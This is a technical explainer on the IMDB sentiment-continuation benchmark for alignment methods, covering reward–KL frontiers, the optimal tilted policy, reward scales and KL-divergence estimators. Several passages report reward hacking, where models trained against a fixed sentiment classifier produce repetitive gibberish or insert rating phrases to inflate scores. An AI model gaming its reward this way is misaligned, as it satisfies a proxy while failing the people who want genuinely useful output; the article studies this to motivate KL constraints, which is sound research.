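# Positive-sentiment IMDB continuation as a test of alignment methods on reward and KL divergence

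## The task and the reward–KL frontier

Positive-sentiment IMDB continuation is a small test task for alignment methods, which push a language model's output toward something people want. The model gets the first few words of a film review from IMDB, the online film database, and writes what comes next. A second model, a sentiment classifier, then estimates how likely the text is to be a favourable review. A method does well if it makes the reviews favourable while changing little else about how the model writes.

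Hugging Face's worked example *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* lists a classifier's outputs for "this movie was really bad!!" and "this movie was really good!!". If "this movie was really" were the prompt, "bad!!" and "good!!" would be two possible continuations. The classifier produces one raw number for the negative label and one for the positive label. Subtracting the negative label's number from the positive label's gives the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the classifier's probability that the text is positive. The log odds are 4.85 for the sentence ending in "good!!", which corresponds to a probability of about 99.2%, and −5.06 for the one ending in "bad!!", or about 0.6%.

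All measurements start from the reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before alignment. "Policy" is a word from reinforcement learning, and here it means only a rule that assigns a probability to every possible continuation y of a prompt x. The reference policy is usually GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, after some further training on film reviews, so it already writes passable reviews of both kinds. The reward r(x, y) is a number that the researcher computes from the classifier's output, for instance the log odds above. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the aligned model π has moved from the reference policy π_ref:

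KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples many continuations from the aligned model, takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each is under that model than under the reference policy, and averages the results. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the aligned model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under that model than under the reference policy.

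### Why reward alone is a poor yardstick

Reward alone can be misleading, because a model can score very highly while writing gibberish. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to raise a sentiment score, with no constraint to keep it close to the original model. It reached mean log odds of around +8.0, or 99.97% positive. It continued three unrelated book passages with the same text, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding a bonus for entropy, or variety in the output, produced different gibberish with about the same score.

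Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, found the same trade-off on film reviews. Without a KL penalty, their models easily reached high reward but had worse perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model.

A classifier learns from real reviews, so its score means little for strings that no reviewer would write. A limit on KL divergence keeps the model near text where the score is still informative. Ziegler and colleagues also made the limit part of the task's definition. Their reward measured style, and they relied on the KL term to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that the limit preserves diversity, because without it a model can give the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

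### The objective and its solution

Putting the two quantities together gives the objective that most of the methods in this field try to maximise:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts x from the dataset and continuations y from the policy π. The positive number β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy stays close to the reference policy when β is large and moves far from it for a little more reward when β is small.

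It is possible to write down the policy that maximises J exactly. It is the optimal tilted policy:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each continuation's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible continuations of the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A continuation with a very high reward can still be rare if its probability under the reference policy is tiny.

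The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give is short. Dividing J by −β turns the problem into minimising the expectation of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm, that of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by Z(x) makes it one, at the cost of a leftover term −log Z(x). What remains to minimise is

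KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x)

averaged over prompts. The second term does not depend on π at all. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same (Gibbs' inequality), so the best choice of π is π_opt.

The optimal tilted policy has a known formula, but sampling from it takes a lot of computation because the formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a 24-token continuation has roughly 10¹¹³ possible forms. The alignment methods that researchers compare on this task are different ways to approximate the optimal policy.

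### Reading a frontier plot

A frontier plot shows KL divergence from the reference policy on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. Each point is one policy. The reference policy is at the left edge, with zero KL divergence and the reward it earns before alignment training. The reward–KL frontier is the highest reward reached at each level of KL divergence, either by one method or by any possible policy.

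The two-continuation example is small enough to compute the whole frontier by hand. Suppose, unrealistically, that the reference policy writes only "good!!" or "bad!!", each half of the time, and that the reward is the log odds. The optimal tilted policy then behaves as follows.

| β | Share of "good!!" | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt (reference policy) | 50% | −0.10 | 0 |
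| 10 | 73% | 2.17 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 88% | 3.65 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 4.85 | 0.69 |

Lowering β increases both KL divergence and reward, but reward rises more slowly as KL grows. The first 0.11 nats of KL add more than two points of reward, while the last 0.04 nats add 0.07. Each β gives one point on the curve, so researchers have to repeat the process at many settings to draw it.

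The setting that experimenters vary depends on the method. For DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse texts, it is β. For best-of-n, which samples n continuations from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, it is n. Setting n to 1 gives the reference policy, and larger values raise both reward and KL. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, can run with a fixed β or with a target KL. With a target, the training loop raises β when the measured divergence is too high and lowers it when the divergence is too low. Ziegler and colleagues introduced such a controller because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare.

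Papers also differ in which policies they plot. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs across all their methods, with target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and β values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. They scored every run after each 100 training steps, so a partly trained model could contribute a point to its method's frontier. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) plots only the final model of each run, with one point per β and error bars. Figures with the same axes can therefore show either the results a method reaches at any point in training or only its final results.

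If one curve lies above another at a KL of, say, 5 nats, the first method obtained more reward for the same departure from the reference policy. The curves can also be compared at equal reward, where the method with the lower KL is better. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this second comparison in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*. They steer a frozen model by altering its internal activations, trace a curve by varying the strength of the intervention, and interpolate to find the KL at which their method matches the reward of a DPO model. A curve that is higher wherever the two overlap dominates the other. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much departure is acceptable. A single point with higher reward but much higher KL doesn't show that a method is better, because the other method might have matched that reward with a weaker penalty.

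For a given reward and reference policy, no method's curve can rise above the one that the optimal tilted policy traces as β varies. A policy with the same KL as the optimal policy at some β but more reward would have a larger J at that β, which the derivation above rules out.

### Where the task came from

The task began as a preliminary test of a method for learning from human preferences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, published on 19 September 2019, announced a project to train language models on human judgements of their output. Before relying on human labellers, Ziegler and colleagues tried their method on a reward they could compute, in what they called the mock sentiment task. The model added 24 tokens to excerpts from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and the reward was the log odds from a classifier they had trained on Amazon product reviews. A simulated labeller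 always chose the continuation with the higher score, and training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as direct access to the reward. The researchers also plotted reward against KL for a small model, next to an estimate of the optimal curve. The later task kept most of this setup but replaced the books with IMDB reviews.

The film-review version of the task came with TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models by reinforcement learning. TRL's GPT-2 example replaced the book excerpts with the openings of reviews from the IMDB dataset, a public collection of 50,000 labelled film reviews. It also replaced the Amazon classifier with one trained on the same film reviews, and took most of its other settings from the 2019 paper. Ramamurthy and colleagues then made IMDB continuation one of the tasks in GRUE, a benchmark released with their library, RL4LMs. They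 scored sentiment and perplexity separately and plotted each over the course of training.

The DPO paper made the reward–KL frontier the customary figure for the task. Rafailov and colleagues used prompts of two to eight tokens, as in the TRL example, but a larger GPT-2. They compared how efficiently each method traded KL for reward, and presented the frontier as evidence that DPO did so better than PPO. Researchers proposing variants of DPO or rivals to it have since had a ready-made comparison.

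Researchers still use this task. Han and colleagues follow the DPO paper's IMDB procedure to test rules for choosing which pairs of texts to label, and judge the rules by the resulting reward–KL frontier. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), a paper on estimating divergences between language models, uses the GPT-2 checkpoint from the TRL example and a DPO-trained copy of it as one of its test pairs.

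Much of the task's appeal is that it needs little compute. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 large has 774 million, and the PPO run in Hugging Face's example takes about two hours on a single V100, an older data-centre chip. Tracing a frontier takes many runs per method, and error bars require still more, so short runs make the task practical even for a group with few machines.

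The task is also attractive because its reward is known. A classifier always returns the same score for the same text and can score as many samples as the experiment needs, which makes the frontier computable. Human judgements of the same kind of text are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues compared four continuations at a time, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers on sentiment only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Rafailov and colleagues had no known reward function for summarisation and dialogue, so they used win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

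The known reward is the classifier's score, which is not the same as a reader's opinion of the review. Rafailov and colleagues call the classifier the ground-truth reward, while Han and colleagues, who ran nearly the same experiment three years later, call it a proxy.

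## Choosing the prompts, the model and the reward scale

Published versions of the IMDB task differ in almost every setting that researchers must choose before training. The table compares three film-review experiments with the 2019 version that used book excerpts. One of the three, not discussed earlier, is from *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024), which used the task to test a way of training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling.

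| Work | Text the model reads and writes | Reference policy | Classifier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Book excerpt, then 24 new tokens | GPT-2 | Trained on Amazon reviews | Log odds |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | Up to 64 tokens of a review, then 48 new tokens | GPT-2, with or without fine-tuning on favourable reviews | DistilBERT, trained on IMDB | Score from 0 to 1 |
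| Rafailov and colleagues | First 2–8 tokens of a review, then a continuation | GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on IMDB | RoBERTa-large, trained for English sentiment | Classifier's score, scale not specified |
| Amini and colleagues | First 2–8 tokens of a review, then a continuation | GPT-2, fine-tuned on IMDB | DistilBERT, trained on IMDB | Positive probability |

DistilBERT and RoBERTa-large are both based on BERT, a language model that Google built to analyze text rather than generate it. RoBERTa-large has about five times as many parameters as DistilBERT.

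### Prompts and continuations

The labelled IMDB reviews are split into 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Amini and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from the training half and 512 evaluation prompts from the test half. Keeping training and evaluation prompts separate matters more when the prompts are long. Sixty-four tokens usually identify a single review, and a model that saw that review during fine-tuning may partly reproduce its original ending. A short opening such as "This movie is" does not identify a review, because many reviews begin that way.

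Prompt length also determines how much of the reviewer's opinion the model is given. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain opening a favourable ending half of the time. Keeping the favourable endings in their original proportions and dropping the rest makes every ending favourable with the smallest possible KL divergence, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the opening is hostile and only one ending in twenty is favourable, the minimum rises to ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A prompt set with many long, negative openings therefore makes the task harder for every method, because making the endings favourable requires a larger departure from the reference policy.

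Some prompts are hard to continue positively even though they aren't negative themselves. One example from Ramamurthy and colleagues stops partway through a plot summary in which a wife is missing and her sister is searching for her. The model they trained with PPO and a KL penalty continued the plot by having the woman killed. The model they trained without a penalty dropped the story within a few words and began praising "a wonderful family movie" about Christmas. This problem rarely arises with prompts of two to eight tokens, because they leave open which film is being reviewed.

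The length of the continuation matters too. Several of the 48-token samples in the same paper stop in mid-sentence, so a classifier trained on whole reviews has to score a fragment. A longer continuation leaves room for a verdict at the end, but it also gives the model more tokens in which to depart from the reference policy, so the KL divergence of the whole text tends to grow. The stopping rule also matters, because a model that can end its text at any point may learn to stop right after a passage of praise. A fixed length prevents this. Rafailov and colleagues give the length of the prompts in the appendix on their sentiment experiment, but not that of the continuations.

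The researcher must also decide whether the classifier scores the continuation alone or together with the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues rank continuations by the classifier's probability for the two together. Their prompts have at most eight tokens, so this is nearly the same as scoring the continuation alone. With a 64-token prompt and a 48-token continuation, the prompt would make up 57% of the scored text, and its sentiment would raise or lower every method's average. Scoring the continuation alone avoids this but can misjudge text whose sentiment depends on the prompt. For example, "which is a shame" means different things after praise for a film and after the news that it flopped.

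### The model and how it samples

The size of GPT-2 affects whether the score is meaningful. The TRL example uses a small language model and a small classifier. Rafailov and colleagues replaced them with GPT-2 large and RoBERTa-large because the default models generated "low-quality text" and the rewards were "somewhat inaccurate". These two problems make each other worse, because poor text is further from the real reviews the classifier learned from, and an inaccurate classifier can't reliably tell which of two poor texts is more favourable.

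The choice of reviews for fine-tuning before alignment can affect the comparison between reward and KL divergence. Ramamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive reviews only, and its average sentiment score rose from 0.489 to 0.539 before any reinforcement learning. If a researcher then used that model as the reference policy, KL divergence would not include this earlier shift, because it measures only the change from the reference. Fine-tuning on both positive and negative reviews avoids this problem.

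The amount of fine-tuning can be unclear even in a careful paper. The DPO paper describes fine-tuning GPT-2 large on IMDB reviews "until convergence" in its main text, but for one epoch on a subset of the data in its appendix. Both may describe the same run, but someone repeating the experiment could easily end up with a different reference policy. Using a public checkpoint removes this ambiguity, and Amini and colleagues used a copy of GPT-2 that was already fine-tuned on IMDB.

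A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling settings determine how those probabilities become text. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 69%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Ramamurthy and colleagues used k = 50 for every method.

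Temperature and top-k both change the policy itself, since the policy is the distribution the text is sampled from. A low temperature and a small k make the text more fluent by reducing strange tokens, but they also remove some of the variety that best-of-n needs. If one method samples at temperature 0.7 and another at 1, part of the gap between their curves may come from the sampler. The settings also have to match when the researcher computes KL divergence. Under top-k sampling, the aligned model can produce a token outside the reference policy's top 50, and the KL divergence between the two truncated policies is then infinite.

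### The classifier

A good reason to choose a classifier trained on IMDB is that it is accurate on film reviews. However, the reference policy was usually trained on the same reviews, so the two models may share quirks. For instance, reviewers on the site often state a numerical rating, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. Some of the continuations that Ramamurthy and colleagues print contain phrases such as "7/10" and "Rating 4 out of 5". A fine-tuned model already produces such phrases readily, so it can use them to raise its score with little increase in KL divergence, even if the rest of the review hardly changes.

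A classifier from another source is less likely to share these habits, though it may be less accurate on films. The Amazon classifier in the 2019 experiments was an extreme case, because it was trained on product reviews but scored passages of fiction. The RoBERTa classifier in the DPO paper is a general model for English sentiment. It also makes errors, and training can exploit the errors of any fixed classifier.

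Ramamurthy and colleagues tested how much data the reward classifier needs by training it on different amounts and running PPO against each version. With no training data for the classifier, the final sentiment score was 0.492, about the same as for GPT-2 without any alignment. The score rose to 0.598 with a classifier trained on 2,000 examples and to 0.605 with one trained on 20,000. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the variation between random seeds. The larger set did seem to help with fluency, as mean perplexity fell from 35.9 to 33.5. These results suggest that a fairly crude classifier is enough to steer a model towards positive sentiment.

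The same researchers also asked people to rate 100 continuations from each method for sentiment. The untrained model averaged 3.10, the supervised model 3.43, PPO with a KL penalty 3.58 and PPO without one 4.36. The classifier's average scores had the same order, which suggests that the classifier is reliable for large differences between methods. This is weaker evidence for small differences, because the raters agreed with each other only slightly on individual texts.

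### Probability or log odds

The researcher can use the classifier's probability p that a text is positive as the reward, or convert p to log odds. The conversion preserves the ranking of texts but changes how far apart their rewards are.

| Positive probability | Log odds | Gain over the row above, as probability | Gain over the row above, as log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | | |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
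| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |

A model that has reached 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 more on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale, going from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the reward about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.99.

The optimal tilted policy multiplies each text's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), so it depends on these gaps in reward. With log odds as the reward and β = 1, the factor is the odds, p/(1−p), and the probability of the text at 0.9999 rises by a factor of 9,999 relative to the text at 0.5. With probability as the reward and the same β, it rises by a factor of 1.65. A β value can therefore be interpreted only if the reward scale is also known.

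Choosing a different β for each scale does not remove the difference. Suppose the reference policy writes only three texts: a neutral one (p = 0.5) 70% of the time, a clearly favourable one (p = 0.99) 29% of the time, and an ecstatic one (p = 0.9999) 1% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy for each reward, with β set so that both policies have the same KL divergence.

| | Reference policy | Optimal for probability (β = 0.1) | Optimal for log odds (β = 1.84) |
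|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neutral text | 70% | 1.7% | 12.2% |
| Share of favourable text | 29% | 94.7% | 61.6% |
| Share of ecstatic text | 1% | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average probability | 0.647 | 0.982 | 0.933 |
| Average log odds | 1.42 | 4.68 | 5.24 |

The policy that is optimal for probability almost stops producing the neutral text and mostly produces the ordinary favourable one. The policy that is optimal for log odds still produces the neutral text about one time in eight, and uses its KL to make the ecstatic text 26 times more common. The two policies have exactly the same KL, but the first would be higher on a plot of average probability and the second would be higher on a plot of average log odds.

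If β had stayed at 0.1 after the switch to log odds, the optimal policy would almost always generate the ecstatic text, and its KL divergence from the reference model would be 4.6 nats.

The optimal policy doesn't change if every reward and β are doubled together. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also doesn't change if the reward is shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So if a classifier read the prompt as well as the continuation, and a gloomy opening took 2 points off the log odds of every continuation, the average score would fall but the optimal policy for log odds would stay the same. If the reward were probability, the same opening would change the optimal policy, because it would lower a text at 0.5 to 0.12 and leave one at 0.9999 almost where it was.

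The scale affects alignment methods in different ways:

- **Best-of-n** picks the same sample on either scale. Only the plotted height of the curve changes.
- **DPO** also ignores the scale if the higher-scoring text in each pair always wins. The scale comes back in if the winner is drawn at random with a probability that depends on the reward gap. In the standard model for this, which Han and colleagues use in their theory, the chance is σ(gap), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The 0.9999 text would then beat the 0.99 text 99% of the time on log odds, but only 50.2% of the time on probability. No gap between two probabilities can exceed 1, so even the best text would lose to the worst at least 27% of the time.
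- **PPO** works with the reward values themselves, and Amini and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to their scale. Their own training objective uses only the rank of a text among samples from the reference policy, so any strictly increasing change of scale leaves it alone.

The choice of reward scale alone can favour one method in a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues took some care over this by running two versions of PPO on the classifier's reward, an off-the-shelf version and one with normalised rewards and further tuning.

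The measure on the vertical axis can also change the ranking in practice. Amini and colleagues plotted their results once by win rate, which depends only on which text scores higher, and once by average reward. They then calculated each method's share of the points on the Pareto front, which are those that no other point beats on both reward and KL. DPO supplied 42% of these points in one plot and 10% in the other, while PPO supplied 4% and 33%.

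Neither probability nor log odds is the correct scale. Probability fits the usual description of the task, writing a favourable review, because a review scored at 0.99 is already favourable. But probability flattens out near 1, where good methods end up, so their curves bunch together. Log odds keep the curves apart, but they depend on the classifier's most extreme outputs being accurate. A probability of 0.9999 implies one error in 10,000, and checking that rate would take tens of thousands of labelled reviews on which the classifier was equally confident. It is safer to train on one scale and report results on both.

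### What a paper has to report

These choices make absolute scores from different papers incomparable. Ramamurthy and colleagues obtained an average of 0.60 with PPO at a KL target of 0.1, using long prompts and a GPT-2 that had not first been fine-tuned on reviews. A higher score from a paper with eight-token prompts might reflect a better method or only an easier task.

Conversion between probability and log odds has to happen text by text, before averaging. If half of a model's texts have a probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9999, the average probability is 0.75, whose log odds are 1.1, but the average of the log odds is 4.6.

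Comparisons within one paper are sounder, because every method there can share the same prompts, reference policy and classifier. For other researchers to repeat such a comparison or add a method to it, the paper has to give:

- the split that the prompts come from, their length in tokens and the number of test prompts;
- the length of the continuations and whether the model may stop early;
- the exact checkpoint of the reference policy, or the data and number of epochs behind it;
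- the temperature and any top-k limit, in training and in evaluation;
- the classifier's checkpoint, its training data and whether it reads the prompt;
- the formula that turns its output into the reward, for training and for the plot;
- the average reward of the reference policy on the test prompts.

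## Measuring the KL divergence

The KL divergence in a frontier plot is always an estimate, unlike the reward, which a classifier computes exactly for any text. The estimate depends on the formula, the unit and the sampling settings.

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would mean multiplying every possible continuation's log ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), by its probability under the aligned model and adding up the products. Like Z(x) in the formula for the optimal tilted policy, this sum has far too many terms to compute, and infinitely many if a text can have any length. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note that efficient algorithms exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but they expect none for neural ones.

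### From whole texts to single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

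Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over texts from the aligned model. To average the term for position t, fix the earlier tokens and average over the next token first. That inner average is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Averaging over the possible beginnings then gives

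KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ], with y_<t sampled from π

Each next-token KL is a sum with only one term per vocabulary token, so it can be computed exactly. The number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with t, so the outer average still has to be estimated by sampling.

### Three estimators

The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages the log ratios of continuations sampled from the aligned model. It is unbiased, so over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true KL. However, individual log ratios vary widely, and they are negative for texts that are less likely under the aligned model than under the reference policy. With few samples, the estimate can therefore be negative, although the true KL never is.

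Schulman (2020) described a way to reduce the scatter in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, using a control variate, a quantity with a known average whose errors tend to offset those of the original estimate. Let ρ be π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), the inverse of the ratio in the plain estimator. Over samples from the aligned model, ρ averages exactly 1, provided that the model can produce every text the reference policy can. Adding ρ − 1 to each log ratio therefore leaves the average unchanged. When a sample's log ratio is high, its ρ is low, so the two deviations partly cancel. Each sample now contributes ρ − 1 − log ρ, which is never negative because log ρ is never more than ρ − 1.

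The Rao–Blackwellized estimator uses the token-by-token formula. It also samples continuations from the aligned model, but at each position it computes the exact next-token KL over the whole vocabulary instead of the log ratio of the sampled token. The sum over positions is unbiased and never negative. This adds little computation, because both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) used the estimator to train a Norwegian model in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* and called the overhead negligible.

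An example with two-token texts shows the difference. Suppose each token is "good" or "bad", and the reference policy picks both tokens at random. The aligned model's first token is "good" 80% of the time. Its second token is "good" 90% of the time after "good" and 60% of the time after "bad". The table gives the value in nats that each estimator returns from a single sample.

| Text | Probability under the aligned model | Plain | Control variate | Rao–Blackwellized |
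|---|---|---|---|---|
| good good | 72% | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| good bad | 8% | −1.14 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| bad good | 12% | −0.73 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| bad bad | 8% | −1.14 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

All three estimators average to the true KL of 0.49 nats. The Rao–Blackwellized value depends only on the first token, because the estimator averages over the second exactly. For texts that start with "good", it is 0.19 nats for the first position plus 0.37 for the second.

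The control variate does well here because no text is much rarer under the aligned model than under the reference policy, but successful alignment makes some texts much rarer. Suppose the reference policy writes a hostile review half of the time and the aligned model only once in 10,000 times. The true KL is 0.69 nats. The control-variate formula gives 0.19 for a favourable review and about 4,990 for a hostile one. These average to 0.69, but 1,000 samples have a 90% chance of containing no hostile review, in which case the estimate is 0.19. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 50 nats, against 0.09 for the plain estimator.

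The Rao–Blackwellized estimator also has a weakness, though a smaller one, because its variance can exceed that of the plain estimator. Amini and colleagues present a proof that this can't happen, and Samuel and colleagues repeat the claim, but it holds for each token's term and can fail for the sum. Suppose the reference policy generates the four two-token texts made from "good" and "bad" equally often, while the aligned model never generates "bad bad" and generates the other three equally often. Every text from the aligned model then has the same log ratio, ln(4/3) or 0.29 nats, so the plain estimator is exact after one sample. The Rao–Blackwellized value is 0.06 if the text starts with "good" and 0.75 if it starts with "bad". The plain log ratios of the two tokens offset each other, and averaging over each token separately removes the offset. The offset is unlikely to be this exact in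 real models, but whether the Rao–Blackwellized estimator has lower variance still needs to be checked by experiment.

All three estimators require the probability that the aligned policy assigns to its own text. Best-of-n and search-based decoding don't directly provide that probability, so researchers use formulas or bounds for the KL divergence instead.

### The estimators on film reviews

Amini and colleagues ran that experiment on IMDB continuation, with a setup similar to the one described earlier for variational best-of-n. They trained the aligned model with DPO on all six pairs from four continuations of each prompt. To measure the KL divergence, they generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 evaluation prompts. They then computed each estimator from 1, 5 or 10 continuations at a time and recorded how much the results varied.

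Schulman's formula adds ρ − 1 with a weight of 1. The researchers also tried the weight that minimises the variance, which they estimated from 1,000 samples.

| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
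| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator cut the standard deviation by about a third, roughly equivalent to doubling the number of samples. The control variate with the best weight made no visible difference. With a weight of 1, the estimate was far noisier than the plain estimator's and too low on average. Both problems were worst for neutral and negative prompts, where the samples occasionally included a negative review that had been common before training.

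The researchers attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing ρ, but it could also be low because the samples missed some rare texts. At a log ratio of 6.76, ρ is about 0.001, so the formula gives roughly 5.76 for a typical continuation. The remaining nat has to come from rare continuations with a very large ρ. If the samples included only some of these, we would expect an estimate between 5.76 and 6.76, such as 6.28.

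This result applies to ρ for a whole text, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. Many training programs apply Schulman's formula to each token separately, and PyTorch includes a function that does this. A single token's ratio is usually much less extreme than a whole text's, so the per-token version should be more stable than the results in the table.

### Effects on training

A noisy KL estimate matters more when it is used in training. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the sentiment reward with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. They used either the plain or the Rao–Blackwellized method to estimate the gradient of the KL penalty, which the training program uses to update the model's parameters. Over five runs with each method, the plain version ended at widely different rewards and KL values, while the Rao–Blackwellized version reached high reward at moderate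 KL every time. They measured the KL of all the runs with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator and saw the same trend with the plain one, so the difference doesn't come from the measurement.

They then trained 18 models with each method, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and pooled the results into one Pareto front of reward and KL. Models trained with the Rao–Blackwellized gradient supplied 76% of the points on the front, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. If the methods were equally good, each would supply about half. These percentages don't give the share of runs that reached the front. 36 final models with one point each also couldn't produce both percentages, so the plot probably includes several checkpoints per run. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with the same number of independent points. The effect is still large for a change that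 leaves the reward, the model and the objective the same.

An estimator can measure KL accurately and still give the wrong gradient. *KDRL* (2025) explains that Schulman's control-variate formula is an unbiased estimate of KL but has a biased gradient. Differentiating the formula directly gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that implementations of GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, do this. Half the squared log ratio, the approximation with which Schulman began his post, is a biased estimate of KL but has an unbiased gradient.

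PPO adds another complication. It updates the model several times on the same batch of samples, so after the first update the samples come from a slightly older policy. Amini and colleagues show that simply inserting exact next-token KLs into the usual PPO estimate biases it, and they warn against doing so.

### Nats per token and nats per text

Some papers report the KL of a whole continuation, and others report the average per token. Even 0.03 nats per token adds up to 1.8 nats over 60 tokens, enough to make a typical continuation about six times more likely than under the reference policy.

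Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for each 24-token continuation in one of their sentiment experiments. Ramamurthy and colleagues define the KL per token in their formulas, and their continuations are always 48 tokens long, so the targets they list (0.02, 0.05 and 0.1) are not directly comparable with the 8 nats.

| Target as published | Tokens | Nats per token | Nats per continuation |
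|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: 8 | 24 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues: 0.02 | 48 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues: 0.05 | 48 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues: 0.1 | 48 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The published KL targets, 8 and 0.1, differ by a factor of 80, but they are on different scales. When both are measured per continuation, the first allows 1.7 times as much KL as the second. When both are measured per token, it allows 3.3 times as much. A target of 10 nats over 24 tokens would be 0.42 nats per token.

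The conversion for Ramamurthy and colleagues assumes that their software follows the formulas in their paper. Their results can't confirm this, because PPO with a target of 0.1 raised the average sentiment score only from 0.489 to 0.602. If every text scored either 0 or 1, an optimal policy could achieve that with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats per continuation. The PPO targets in the DPO paper can't be converted, because the paper doesn't specify the length of its continuations.

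The unit also changes the effect of a given β. If the penalty uses the average KL per token, β has to be 60 times larger for a 60-token text to match a penalty on the sum. The KL of the whole continuation is the natural choice for frontier plots, because the reward is also computed on the whole text and the formula for the optimal tilted policy uses whole-text probabilities.

### Common mistakes

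One mistake is to compute the divergence in the wrong direction. In the example with one hostile review in 10,000, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 3.9. Papers use the name "reverse KL" for both directions. It means KL(π ‖ π_ref) in *A Comedy of Estimators*, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). The notation also varies, with samples coming from q in Schulman's post and from p in the paper by Amini and colleagues. Ramamurthy and colleagues print the log ratio with its sign reversed, which would make the average negative. A reliable check is that the samples come from the aligned model and its log probability has the plus sign.

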